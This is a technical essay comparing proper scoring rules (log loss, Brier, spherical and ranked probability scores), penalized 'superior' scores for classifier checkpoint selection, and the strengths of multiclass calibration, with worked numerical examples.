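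Log loss is essentially the only proper local score, so anyone who insists on locality must also accept its heavy penalties when outcomes given small probabilities happen. The economist Reinhard Selten objected that a forecaster who wrongly gives something a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty, and that there is rarely a good reason to choose 10⁻⁵ over 10⁻¹⁰. McCutcheon replies that the penalty is only about 40 bits even when an event forecast at one in a trillion happens. For the toss of a fair coin, it hardly matters on average whether a forecaster gives "lands on its edge" 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰ when the truth is 10⁻⁵, because the event almost never happens. This reply works for a few rare classes, but not for a forecast of exactly zero.

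### Ruling out a false class

Someone can think that the spread matters and still object to how much weight the Brier score gives it. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, consider a detective with three suspects, Tom, Dick and Harry. Tom is guilty, but the detective's probabilities are (1/7, 3/7, 3/7). New evidence proves that Harry is innocent but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The detective rules out Harry and keeps the ratio between Tom's and Dick's probabilities the same, which gives (1/4, 3/4, 0).

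The Brier score gets worse, rising from 1.102 to 1.125, even though Tom's squared gap shrinks from 0.735 to 0.563. The total squared gap for the two innocent men grows from 0.367 to 0.563 because Dick now has all of their probability. The table below also includes a detective who moves all of Harry's share to Dick.

| Probabilities for Tom (guilty), Dick and Harry | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical score (higher is better) |
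|---|---|---|---|
| (1/7, 3/7, 3/7), before the evidence | 1.946 | 1.102 | 0.229 |
| (1/4, 3/4, 0), after the evidence | 1.386 | 1.125 | 0.316 |
| (1/7, 6/7, 0), Harry's share all goes to Dick | 1.946 | 1.469 | 0.164 |

The spherical score gets worse with the shift to (1/7, 6/7, 0), which concentrates the remaining probability on one wrong class, but it still improves when the evidence clears Harry. Log loss also improves when Harry is cleared, but the shift leaves it unchanged.

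The Brier score can keep getting worse over a long investigation. Lewis and Fallis suppose that each innocent suspect starts out three times as probable as the guilty one, and that the detective clears the innocent suspects one at a time. With n innocent suspects left, the Brier score is 9n(n + 1)/(3n + 1)². It rises from 1.030 with ten left to 1.125 with one left, and falls to zero only when the last is cleared. Log loss improves at every step.

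These numbers come from the later of two papers. Dunn reports that the same philosophers used the forecasts (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/3, 2/3, 0) in a 2016 article. When the first class is the true one, moving from the first forecast to the second raises the Brier score from 0.875 to 0.889 but lowers log loss from 1.386 to 1.099.

The example is consistent with the Brier score being proper, because the detective does not know that Tom is guilty. Given the evidence about Harry, the detective assigns probability 1/4 to Tom and 3/4 to Dick. Under those probabilities, the old forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.673 and the new one 0.375. The score gets slightly worse if Tom did it and much better if Dick did. Lewis and Fallis accept this. They ask whether the detective is in fact closer to the truth when Tom did it, which a score meant to measure accuracy should be able to show.

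Log loss also has a counterexample, but only in a form that penalizes the probability given to false classes. The ordinary form applies to a list of classes of which exactly one is true. Philosophers who want to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability need a score that also works when the numbers do not add up to one. Ordinary log loss fails here, because someone who was certain of all three suspects' guilt would get a perfect score. The alternative, which Lewis and Fallis call the symmetric log rule, also adds −ln(1 − q) for each false class with probability q. Multi-label classifiers often use the same sum, since several of their labels can be correct at once.

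Under this symmetric rule, the move from (1/7, 3/7, 3/7) to (1/4, 3/4, 0) is still an improvement. The move from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) is not, because the score rises from 3.80 to 3.89. Lewis and Fallis show that the problem is general for continuous, strictly proper scores that add up a separate penalty for each class and treat truth and falsity symmetrically:

1. If you think a yes-or-no question is a toss-up, a strictly proper score must make 0.5 your best answer. So the penalty for answering 0.5 is less than the average of the penalties for being certain and right and for being certain and wrong.

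2. Now take two false classes. Giving each of them 0.5 therefore costs less than giving one of them 1 and the other 0.

3. When the true class has a probability of zero, ruling out one of two equally probable false classes does exactly this, so the score gets worse. Because the penalties are continuous, it still gets worse when the true class has a tiny probability above zero.

### Does it matter which falsehood gets the probability?

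In a 2015 blog post that Dunn quotes, the philosophers Brian Knab and Miriam Schoenfield defend a principle called "Falsity Distributions Don't Matter", on which accuracy depends only on the probability given to the true theory and the total given to the false ones. Since these two amounts add up to one, the principle is the same as locality. Lewis and Fallis do not rely on this principle. They grant, for the sake of argument, that concentrating probability on one falsehood can be bad, and object only when this outweighs the gain from clearing a suspect.

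Dunn replies that ruling out a false possibility can make a forecast worse, because some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others. Philosophers call this closeness verisimilitude. In a weather version of Dunn's example, tomorrow brings rain, wind and frost. A forecaster gives 0.80 to "no rain, but wind and frost", 0.19 to "rain, but no wind or frost", and 0.003 to each of the other three combinations that include rain. The forecaster then learns that it will rain. Nearly all the probability moves to "rain, but no wind or frost", and the chances of wind and of frost each fall from 0.81 to about 0.03. Log loss improves because the true combination has become about five times as probable, but the forecaster, who was badly wrong only about rain, is now badly wrong about both wind and frost.

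The Brier score gets worse here, as Dunn thinks it should, but the agreement is luck. If tomorrow brings rain and wind but no frost, the new forecast is better on two of the three questions, yet the Brier score changes by the same amount as before because it doesn't depend on which combinations resemble each other. Dunn proposes scoring the separate statements about rain, wind and frost and giving them most of the weight.

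This does not help with Tom, Dick and Harry, since Dick is no closer to being Tom than Harry is. Lewis and Fallis make this point, and Dunn relies instead on the harm of putting too much probability on one falsehood. How much is too much depends on the score, and Dunn does not choose a score.

Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, questions whether the evidence about Harry affects Tom and Dick equally. Both probabilities grow by a factor of 1.75, but Tom's rises by 0.107 and Dick's by 0.321. Park proves that the Brier score never gets worse when the true class gains at least as many percentage points as each of the others. The spherical score fails this standard. When the first class is true and the forecast goes from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.75, 0.25, 0), the first two classes each gain 0.05, but the spherical score worsens from 0.953 to 0.949.

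Park doubts ratios because they ignore how specific a claim is. Suppose a hidden card is a heart and your lottery ticket, which has a 1% chance of winning, will win. Learning that the card is not black doubles the probability that both are true, from 0.0025 to 0.005. It also doubles the probability of the false claim that the card is a diamond, from 0.25 to 0.50. Park doubts that you are now better off, and the Brier score also gets worse, rising from 1.369 to 1.485.

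I find differences a less natural measure of evidence. When evidence does not distinguish between two suspects, Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. When both rise, the more probable suspect gains more points, so under Park's standard the evidence would favor him. Log loss passes both tests because the true class gains probability in each.

### Examples from the history of science

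Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) argue in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress* that such cases are common in science. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. The result ruled out a stationary ether but could not distinguish an ether dragged along by the Earth from no ether at all, the correct hypothesis. Lewis and colleagues give a physicist of the time probabilities of 0.04 for no ether and 0.48 each for a stationary and a dragged ether. After the experiment, the probabilities are about 0.08 for no ether, 0.92 for a dragged ether and 0 for a stationary one, and the Brier score worsens from 1.38 to 1.69.

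They find the same pattern in Foucault's 1850 measurement of the speed of light in water and in Semmelweis's work on hand-washing. They estimated all the starting probabilities themselves, but modest changes would not affect the result in these cases.

One of their examples works only because of rounding. It gives probabilities for the causes of autism, as seen by research in 1999: 0.45 for environmental causes other than the MMR vaccine (the truth), 0.50 for no environmental causes and 0.05 for the vaccine. They report that ruling out the vaccine worsens the Brier score from 0.555 to 0.562, but they first rounded the new probabilities to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, the score is 0.554, a slight improvement. The example does work if the vaccine starts at 0.01 and "no environmental causes" at 0.54, because the score then rises from 0.594 to 0.595.

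The paper used this example to answer the objection that the Brier score gets worse only when one false hypothesis ends up with nearly all the probability. It also gives a case with eleven hypotheses in which no false hypothesis ends up with a probability much above 0.10. That case is correct, but the score rises by only 0.00002. So the effect can occur without a dominant false hypothesis, but it is then very small.

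Lewis and colleagues also test the reply about closeness to the truth. Semmelweis's result becomes an improvement if the score gives extra weight to the separate questions of whether childbed fever spreads on hands and whether microbes cause it. This kind of weighting does not do the same for Foucault's result, because the theory he ruled out and the one he supported were about equally far from the modern view. Lewis and colleagues note that ordinary log loss avoids all these counterexamples.

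### When the classes have a natural order

Closeness is easiest to define when the classes come in order, like school grades. Douven's *Scoring in Context* compares three teachers who each give C, the outcome that occurs, a probability of 0.4. David gives A 0.1 and B 0.5, Emma gives A 0.5 and B 0.1, and Frank gives each 0.3. If A, B and C are election candidates, there is no reason to prefer David's forecast to Emma's. If they are grades, David's seems better, because a B is closer to a C than an A is. Log loss gives all three teachers the same score, while the Brier score ranks Frank first and ties the other two.

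One remedy is to keep the squared gaps of the Brier score and give more weight to classes further from the true one, but Douven proves that every such rule is improper. With one choice of weights, David's honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.123, but he could lower the penalty to 0.118 by reporting 0.146 for A, 0.548 for B and 0.306 for C. If he adopted those numbers as his real opinion, he would want to change them again, and after 442 rounds he would be 83% sure of a B without having learned anything about the student. Douven does not think this rules out such scores for every purpose, but it is a serious drawback.

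The ranked probability score takes the order of the classes into account by comparing running totals. The forecast's running total at each class is the probability it gives to that class and all lower ones. The outcome's running total is 0 before the true class and 1 from there on. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the two totals at each class, and lower is better. It is strictly proper, because each squared difference is a Brier score for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a grade is C or lower.

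Suppose the classes are now ordered A, B, C from lowest to highest, and the true class is A. The last cumulative total is always 1 and adds nothing to the score, so W scores (1 − 0.40)² + (1 − 0.75)² = 0.36 + 0.0625 = 0.4225.

| Forecast | Running totals | Ranked probability score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.4500 | 0.540 |
| V = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) | 0.40, 0.95 | 0.3625 | 0.665 |
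| W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) | 0.40, 0.75 | 0.4225 | 0.545 |
| W′ = (0.40, 0.25, 0.35) | 0.40, 0.65 | 0.4825 | 0.545 |

W now scores better than W′ on a single label, which cannot happen under a symmetric rule. V has the worst Brier score of the four but the best ranked probability score, because nearly all of its misplaced probability is on the class next to the true one. If A is the middle class instead, W and W′ tie at 0.185 because B and C are equally far from it.

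Football forecasters disagree about whether a score should depend on how the remaining probability is spread. Some recommend the ranked probability score because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, compared this score with the Brier score and log loss in two simulation experiments. Log loss performed best, which led Wheatcroft to doubt that sensitivity to the distance between outcomes is useful here.

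The running examples suggest that the ranked probability score may need more data to identify the better forecast. Suppose W gives the true chances of a home win, a draw and an away win, and we want to use match results to tell whether W or W′ is better. By the same test as for the photographs, the ranked probability score needs about 300 matches, compared with 240 for log loss or the Brier score. Other pairs of forecasts may behave differently.

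Du adds that the ranked probability score does not always reward probability close to the outcome. The score depends on how the forecast divides probability on either side of the outcome, so a forecast can score well with little probability at or near it. Suppose a match ends in a draw. One forecaster gave 0.45 to a home win, 0.10 to a draw and 0.45 to an away win, and another gave 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. The first has the better (lower) ranked probability score, 0.405 to 0.4925, even though it gave the draw less than half as much probability. Log loss and the Brier score both favor the second.

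## Can a misclassified forecast score better than a correct one, and should it?

The Brier score grades U, which ranks the true class first, better than V, which ranks it second. But neither the Brier score nor log loss always puts a right answer ahead of a wrong one, as two new forecasts show. The true class again comes first:

R = (0.34, 0.33, 0.33)

M = (0.49, 0.51, 0)

R ranks the true class first by one percentage point and so classifies correctly, while M ranks it second by two points and misclassifies. M still has the better Brier score (0.520 against 0.653) and the better log loss (0.713 against 1.079) because it gives the true class a probability of 0.49, compared with R's 0.34.

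The example, with its classes reordered, comes from *Superior Scoring Rules*, a package page on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The page gives the log losses as 0.310 and 0.469 because it uses base-10 logarithms, which does not affect the comparison.

A misclassified forecast can get a better (lower) Brier score than a correct one even when both give the true class the same probability. This cannot happen with three classes, but it can with four. If the first class is the true one, the correct forecast (0.30, 0.29, 0.29, 0.12) scores 0.673, while the misclassified forecast (0.30, 0.31, 0.195, 0.195) scores 0.662 because it spreads the remaining probability more evenly.

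### Adding a penalty for wrong answers

The package's developers call a scoring rule superior if every correctly classified forecast scores better than every misclassified one. To get this property, they add a fixed penalty whenever the top class is wrong. With c classes, the two new scores are:

Penalized Brier score = Brier score, plus (c − 1)/c if the forecast is misclassified

Penalized log loss = log loss, plus ln c if the forecast is misclassified

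With three classes, the penalties are 0.667 for the Brier score and 1.099 for log loss. They raise M's scores to 1.187 and 1.812, while R's scores don't change, so R now scores better on both. Each penalty equals the worst score a correct forecast can get, so a misclassified forecast always scores worse than a correct one.

The developers tested the scores as a way to choose which version of a neural network to keep. A network learns over many passes through its training data, called epochs. People often save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each epoch and keep the one that scores best on separate validation data. They may also stop training once that score stops improving. The developers tested both practices on nine datasets, mostly of sensor readings, with 3 to 13 classes. One task was to identify a driver from the car's motion.

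The networks were compared on macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages over the classes. In all 18 comparisons, selecting by the penalized Brier score gave a network with a higher macro-F1 than selecting by the ordinary Brier score. The gain averaged 3.0 points out of 100 and ranged from 0.03 to 7.1. Selecting by penalized log loss also gave a higher macro-F1 in all 18 of its comparisons, by 1.8 points on average.

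These results are less impressive than they look. Macro-F1 depends only on the predicted classes, which favors a score that includes a count of wrong predictions. The developers did not measure calibration, so the tests could not show whether the gain came with worse calibration.

### How large does the penalty need to be?

Ahmadian (2026), one of the developers, later returned to the size of the penalty in *Minimal Superior Penalties* and worked out the ranges of scores that correct and misclassified forecasts can receive. The penalty only has to separate the two ranges. The argument, slightly shortened, is as follows, where p is the probability of the true class.

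1. In a correct forecast, no competitor has more than p, so the square of each competitor's probability is at most p times that probability. The competitors share 1 − p, so their squares add up to at most p(1 − p). The Brier score is therefore at most (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p. Since the top class has a probability of at least 1/c, the score is at most (c − 1)/c. The forecast that gives every class 1/c reaches this limit if the tie counts as correct.

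2. In a misclassified forecast, some competitor has at least p. The Brier score is therefore at least (1 − p)² + p², which is never below 1/2. Forecasts close to (0.50, 0.50, 0) come close to this limit, and M is one of them.

3. The log loss of a correct forecast is at most ln c, because p is at least 1/c. The log loss of a misclassified forecast is at least ln 2, because p is at most 1/2.

4. The penalty has to lift the bottom of the misclassified range to the top of the correct one. For the Brier score this takes (c − 1)/c − 1/2, which equals (c − 2)/(2c). For log loss it takes ln c − ln 2, or ln(c/2).

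The score ranges of correct and misclassified forecasts overlap when there are more than two classes, and the overlap grows with the number of classes. With two classes, the ranges meet at a single point, so no penalty for misclassification is needed.

| Classes | Smallest Brier penalty | Published Brier penalty | Ratio | Smallest log loss penalty | Published log loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
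| 3 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 4.00 | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 2.25 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.950 | 2.11 | 2.303 | 2.996 |
| 47 | 0.479 | 0.979 | 2.04 | 3.157 | 3.850 |

The published penalties are larger than necessary because they equal the highest score a correct forecast can get and ignore the lowest score a misclassified one can get. That minimum is 1/2 for the Brier score and ln 2 for log loss, so a penalty only needs to cover the difference between the two scores. With three classes, the smallest sufficient Brier penalty raises M's score to 0.687, above R's 0.653.

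The original tests may have applied an even larger penalty. According to Ahmadian, the released code averages the squared gaps over the classes instead of adding them up, but leaves the penalty unchanged. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of c − 1 to the usual Brier score for c classes, or 12 for thirteen classes, although 0.423 would be enough. The pseudocode in an early version of the work does reduce the penalty to match the averaging, so anyone who reuses the method should check which version they have.

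### Why the penalized scores are still strictly proper

Adding a misclassification penalty to the Brier score or log loss gives forecasters no incentive to exaggerate. Like the zero-one score, the penalty depends only on whether the top class is the true one, so it is proper but not strictly proper. No forecast has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, although others may match it. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, so when the penalty is added to either, only the honest forecast has the lowest expected total, whatever the size of the penalty.

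Accuracy, the average zero-one score, is a proper scoring rule, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) repeats the common claim that it is not. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) correct this claim in *Properization* and place the zero-one score within a more general result. For any table of losses, it is proper to score a forecast by finding the action with the lowest expected loss under that forecast, then assigning the loss that this action incurs for the true class.

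This general result also shows that the penalty can differ from one kind of mistake to another, a possibility Ahmadian leaves open. The score is still strictly proper if the forecast's answer is the action with the lowest expected penalty, which may not be the most probable class.

The developers' original proof reached the right conclusion but wrongly assumed that an honest forecast has the same expected score with and without the penalty. An honest forecast is also penalized whenever a class other than its top one occurs. If the true probabilities are (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the published Brier penalty for an honest forecast averages 0.333.

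### What to do about exact ties

When two classes tie for the highest probability, whether the forecast counts as correct depends on the convention. Ahmadian compares three conventions, and the proof fails under two of them.

The released code counts a tie as correct if the true class is among the tied classes, so a forecast that gives every class the same probability never incurs the penalty. With true probabilities of (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), a forecast of exactly those probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.620 and incurs the penalty half the time. The uniform forecast scores 0.667, so it is the better choice whenever the penalty is above 0.093. The published penalty is 0.667. In a simulation with thirteen classes, the uniform forecast scored better than the exact one for 2,999 of 3,000 randomly drawn sets of true probabilities.

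The strict convention, which counts every tie as wrong, fails when the true probabilities are tied. If they are (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), a forecaster who reports them exactly is always penalized. One who reports (0.401, 0.399, 0.20) is penalized only 60% of the time, though the two forecasts have almost the same Brier score.

The third convention breaks ties by a fixed order, such as always choosing the class listed first. Most software does this when it picks a top class, and it keeps the penalized scores strictly proper. Its one small drawback is that the smallest penalty in the table is no longer quite enough. With three classes and a penalty of exactly 1/6, the uniform forecast scores 0.667 when the first class is true. The forecast (0.50, 0.50, 0) also scores 0.667 when the second class is true, even though it counts as wrong. Any penalty above 1/6 separates the two scores.

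Trained networks rarely produce exact ties, so the lenient convention probably had no effect on the published results. Ties do occur before training and in software that stores probabilities with few digits.

### Does a larger penalty choose better models?

Ahmadian also tested the effect of the penalty's size in practice. The main experiment used two image collections with ten classes each, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. Each collection had four training conditions, with full data, reduced data, data with some labels deliberately changed, and reduced data with some labels changed. The last three conditions also used a smaller network. For each of the eight combinations of collection and condition, Ahmadian trained five networks from different random starting points.

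Training always used ordinary log loss. Ahmadian saved each network's validation forecasts after every epoch, then worked out which checkpoint each penalty would have selected. The penalties could therefore affect only the choice of checkpoint.

The planned comparison was between the published penalty and a penalty just above the smallest sufficient one. For the Brier score, the smaller penalty gave a macro-F1 0.0036 lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0092 lower to 0.0020 higher. For log loss, the gap was 0.0034, and its interval also included zero. The two Brier penalties tied exactly in five of the eight combinations.

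Treating every network and selection method as a separate observation gives 90 pairs, including a later addition to the experiment, and a p-value of 0.034. Ahmadian rejects this calculation because many of those pairs share a training run or dataset. But with only eight combinations from two datasets, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of this size.

Four of the eight combinations had a validation macro-F1 below 0.90, which left room for improvement. In these four, the averages changed steadily as the Brier penalty grew. The table gives these averages for the selected networks on test data. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the probability given to the top class and how often that class is right.

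| Brier penalty | Macro-F1 | Expected calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 0.194 | 1.230 |
| Just above the smallest (0.400001) | 0.640 | 0.208 | 1.235 |
| Published (0.9) | 0.648 | 0.225 | 1.246 |
| Very large (50) | 0.653 | 0.248 | 1.271 |

Every gain in macro-F1 came with worse calibration and worse log loss. Ahmadian had expected macro-F1 to level off once the penalty was large enough to make the score superior, but it did not. Ahmadian describes the rise as a pattern in the averages, not an established effect.

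EMNIST Balanced, a third dataset of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes, did not follow the pattern. Ahmadian added it after settling the original design. Selection gave the same checkpoints for every penalty from 0 to 0.718, with a macro-F1 of 0.8907. The published penalty gave 0.8900 and the largest ones 0.8898, while calibration error rose from 0.014 to 0.019. Because this was a single dataset with full training data, the difference may not be due to the number of classes.

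The experiment also included a control to test whether superiority itself helped or whether giving errors more weight was enough. The control was a weighted average of the Brier score and the error rate, which Ahmadian assumed would not be superior. But if the error rate gets weight w, the average ranks models exactly as the penalized Brier score would with a penalty of wc/(1 − w). With ten classes, a weight of 0.25 corresponds to a penalty of 3.33, and any weight above 0.038 makes the score superior. Every nonzero weight in the experiment was far above that, so the control could not show whether extra weight on errors would help without superiority.

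There is also reason to doubt that superiority itself matters when choosing a checkpoint, because it only constrains how a score orders pairs of single forecasts, whereas choosing a checkpoint means comparing averages over a whole validation set. Each checkpoint's average score rises linearly with the penalty, with no jump or bend where the score becomes superior. With ties broken by a fixed order, the Brier score is not quite superior with a penalty of 0.4 and is superior with a penalty of 0.400001, but the results for the two penalties agreed to four decimal places.

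A superior score does not guarantee that the more accurate model gets the better average. Suppose one model is right on 60 of 100 examples, always with a forecast like R, and puts all its probability on a wrong class for the other 40. A second model is right on only 50, each time with all its probability on the true class, and gives forecasts like M for the rest. With the published penalty, the first model's average Brier score is 1.459 and the second's is 0.593, so the less accurate model scores much better.

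### A wrong answer can be the better forecast

The argument for superiority rests on the idea that a right answer should never score worse than a wrong one. But as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out, a label is only one draw from the true probabilities, like the toss of a possibly biased coin. A forecast can match those probabilities and still rank the true class second, as V did.

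Suppose M gives the true probabilities for a hundred similar photographs, so 49 belong to the first class and 51 to the second. One classifier forecasts M for all of them and another forecasts R.

| True class | Photographs | Brier score of M | Brier score of R | Penalized Brier score of M | Penalized Brier score of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49 | 0.520 | 0.653 | 1.187 | 0.653 |
| Second | 51 | 0.480 | 0.673 | 0.480 | 1.340 |
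| Average | | 0.500 | 0.664 | 0.826 | 1.004 |

On the 49 photographs of the first class, M is misclassified and R is correct. But M is still the better forecast for them, because nobody could have known from the photograph which class the label would name. On these photographs, M does better under the ordinary Brier score and R does better under the penalized one. Over all hundred photographs, M does better under both because both are strictly proper, so the penalty isn't needed to identify the best forecast.

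The penalty makes a difference when both forecasts are imperfect. Suppose the true probabilities are W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). One forecaster says (0.37, 0.38, 0.25), which is close but has the wrong class on top. Another says (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), which has the right class on top but is overconfident. These are their expected scores:

| Forecast | Brier score | With the smallest penalty (0.167) | With the published penalty (0.667) |
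|---|---|---|---|
| (0.37, 0.38, 0.25) | 0.657 | 0.765 | 1.090 |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.670 | 0.770 | 1.070 |

The published penalty reverses the order, but the smallest penalty does not. As the penalty grows, differences in the probabilities matter less, until the score is close to an error count with ties broken by the Brier score.

The penalty also makes the score jump after a tiny change in the forecast. Moving 0.02 from the second class to the first turns M into (0.51, 0.49, 0). This improves the Brier score from 0.520 to 0.480 without the penalty, but from 1.187 to 0.480 with the published penalty. Such jumps could make the choice of checkpoint less stable, although Ahmadian found no consistent effect on how much the chosen epoch varied between training runs.

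### Users who act only on the top class

A phone app may name the plant in a photograph without showing any probabilities. If all mistakes are equally bad for the user, M's 0.49 on the correct plant doesn't help, and R's narrow lead for the correct plant is as useful as certainty would be. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues for judging classifiers by the consequences of the decisions people make with them. By that standard, this user has a good reason to rank R above M.

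The same user has little reason to use a penalized Brier score, though, because accuracy already measures what matters to them. In Ahmadian's experiment, choosing checkpoints by validation macro-F1 gave an average of 0.7006 over the five harder combinations, including the 47-class one. Choosing by error rate gave 0.7001, and so did the control at its largest weights. Adding a Brier score has one practical advantage, which is that it can separate two checkpoints with the same number of errors.

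Other users act on the probabilities at different thresholds. One person takes an umbrella at a 20% chance of rain and another at 60%. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) notes that a proper score corresponds to a spread of such thresholds, and that the Brier score weights them equally. The zero-one score is the special case of a single threshold, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) places at one half for yes-or-no questions.

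With two classes, a penalized Brier score therefore represents a group of users who have all kinds of thresholds, with an extra share acting at one half. The same idea applies to an app that names the most likely plant and also shows its probability. For such a group, the size of the penalty should depend on how many users act only on the top answer and how much a wrong answer harms them. The smallest superior penalty is calculated only from the two score ranges, so the right penalty for a given group could well be smaller.

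## Does calibration guarantee the right order of classes?

A classifier can pass both of the usual calibration tests and still put the wrong class second in half of its forecasts, or put the wrong class first. The strictest kind of calibration guarantees the right order, but only on average over all the examples that get the same forecast.

### Three strengths of calibration

Definitions of calibration differ in which examples they group together before comparing probabilities with frequencies. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give three, which are written here with a vertical bar for "among the examples where":

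Confidence calibration: P(the top class is true | the top probability is s) = s, for every s

Class-wise calibration: P(class k is true | class k has probability s) = s, for every class k and every s

Full calibration: P(class k is true | the whole forecast is (s₁, s₂, …)) = sₖ, for every class k and every forecast

Confidence calibration groups the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for classes A, B and C with every other forecast whose top probability is 0.5, whichever class is on top. Class-wise calibration checks B's probability across all forecasts that give B 0.3. Full calibration groups the forecast only with identical forecasts.

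Full calibration implies both confidence calibration and class-wise calibration, because probabilities that are right for every separate forecast are still right when forecasts are pooled. The reverse does not hold. Suppose a classifier gives classes A, B and C the probabilities U = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) for photographs whose true probabilities are V = (0.40, 0.55, 0.05). Its top class, A, is correct 40% of the time, so it has perfect confidence calibration, even though B is the most likely class for every photograph. It fails class-wise calibration because it gives B a probability of 0.30, while B occurs 55% of the time.

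### Estimating the errors

Probabilities rarely repeat exactly, so people usually sort them into bins, such as 0.4 to 0.5, and compare averages within each bin:

Binned confidence error = the sum over bins of (share of examples in the bin) × |average top probability − share of top classes that are right|

The binned class-wise error does the same with each class's probabilities, then averages over the classes, sometimes giving common classes more weight. The binned confidence error is the expected calibration error from Ahmadian's experiments.

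The choice of bins can hide large errors. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) gives an example in which half of the top probabilities are 0.45 and half are 0.55. The top classes are right 5% of the time in the first half and 95% of the time in the second. A bin from 1/3 to 2/3 contains both halves, so its average top probability is 0.50, its accuracy is 50%, and the binned error is zero. With the two halves in separate bins, the error is 0.40.

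Full calibration is much harder to check than class-wise calibration, because the forecasts in each group have to match on every class. If we round all probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 66 possible forecasts with three classes and 92,378 with ten. With a thousand classes there are about 3 × 10²³, so almost no forecast would occur twice. Class-wise calibration needs only eleven groups per class, or 11,000 for a thousand classes.

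Better methods do not remove the problem. Hegazy and colleagues explain that the number of examples needed to estimate calibration error grows exponentially with the number of classes, even if the true frequencies vary smoothly with the forecast. Without an assumption like this, no method can estimate the error reliably, even for two classes. Most published calibration results therefore concern the top class or one class at a time.

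### Class-wise calibration with the wrong order

The six-order classifier is a hypothetical classifier that issues all six orderings of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) equally often. The table lists its forecasts and the true class probabilities for the examples that receive each one.

| Forecast for A, B, C | True probabilities for A, B, C | Are the second and third classes in the right order? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | No |
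| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | No |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | No |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | Yes |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | Yes |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | Yes |

Confidence calibration is perfect because the top class always gets a probability of 0.5 and is correct half the time. Class-wise calibration is also perfect. Two of the forecasts give A a probability of 0.3, and its true probabilities in those cases are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3. Two others give A 0.2, and its true probabilities there are 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.2. The same holds for B and C. Yet half of the forecasts put the second and third classes in the wrong order.

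The errors cancel because class-wise calibration pools all forecasts that give a class the same probability, even if they give the other classes different probabilities. Full calibration checks each complete forecast separately, and this classifier does not meet it. Among the examples with the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for classes A, B and C, B occurs 20% of the time and C 30%.

Class-wise calibration does not guarantee that the class ranked first is the most likely one, either. Suppose the classifier instead issues the six orderings of W = (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). For the first three orderings in the table, let the classes with forecasts of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 have true probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. For the last three, let them be 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Confidence and class-wise calibration are still perfect, but the first three forecasts put the wrong class first and the last three swap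 second and third place.

### Full calibration with the wrong order

A fully calibrated classifier can still put the classes in the wrong order for individual examples. Suppose a classifier gives every photograph the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for classes A, B and C. Half of the photographs show daytime scenes, with true probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and half show night scenes, with true probabilities of (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The true probabilities average to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the classifier is fully calibrated. It also gives A the right probability on every photograph. But it ranks B above C for the night scenes, where C is more likely.

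The top class can be wrong in the same way. Perez-Lebel and colleagues describe a group of people to whom a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer. Half of the group could all have cancer while only 20% of the other half do, which averages to 60%. The forecast ranks "cancer" above "no cancer" for everyone, although "no cancer" is four times as likely in the second half.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that respected textbooks and papers often blur this distinction and treat calibrated probabilities as the true probabilities of each example. Even the best possible accuracy would not justify this. They construct a calibrated yes-or-no classifier whose probabilities are wrong for every example but always on the correct side of the threshold, so it makes the best possible decision every time.

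### Splitting a score into three losses

A proper score can be split into parts that show where the constant classifier goes wrong. Perez-Lebel and colleagues credit this split to a 2015 paper by Kull and Flach. It uses four lists of numbers for each example:

S = the forecast

C = the observed class frequencies among all examples with that forecast

Q = the example's own true probabilities

Y = the label

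For the Brier score, the split works as follows.

1. The label Y equals Q on average, so the gap between them averages to zero. The expected squared distance from S to Y is therefore the squared distance from S to Q plus the expected squared distance from Q to Y.

2. Among examples with the same forecast, S and C are fixed and Q averages to C. The average squared distance from S to Q is therefore the squared distance from S to C plus the average squared distance from C to Q.

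Putting the steps together gives:

average Brier score = calibration loss (S to C) + grouping loss (C to Q) + irreducible loss (Q to Y)

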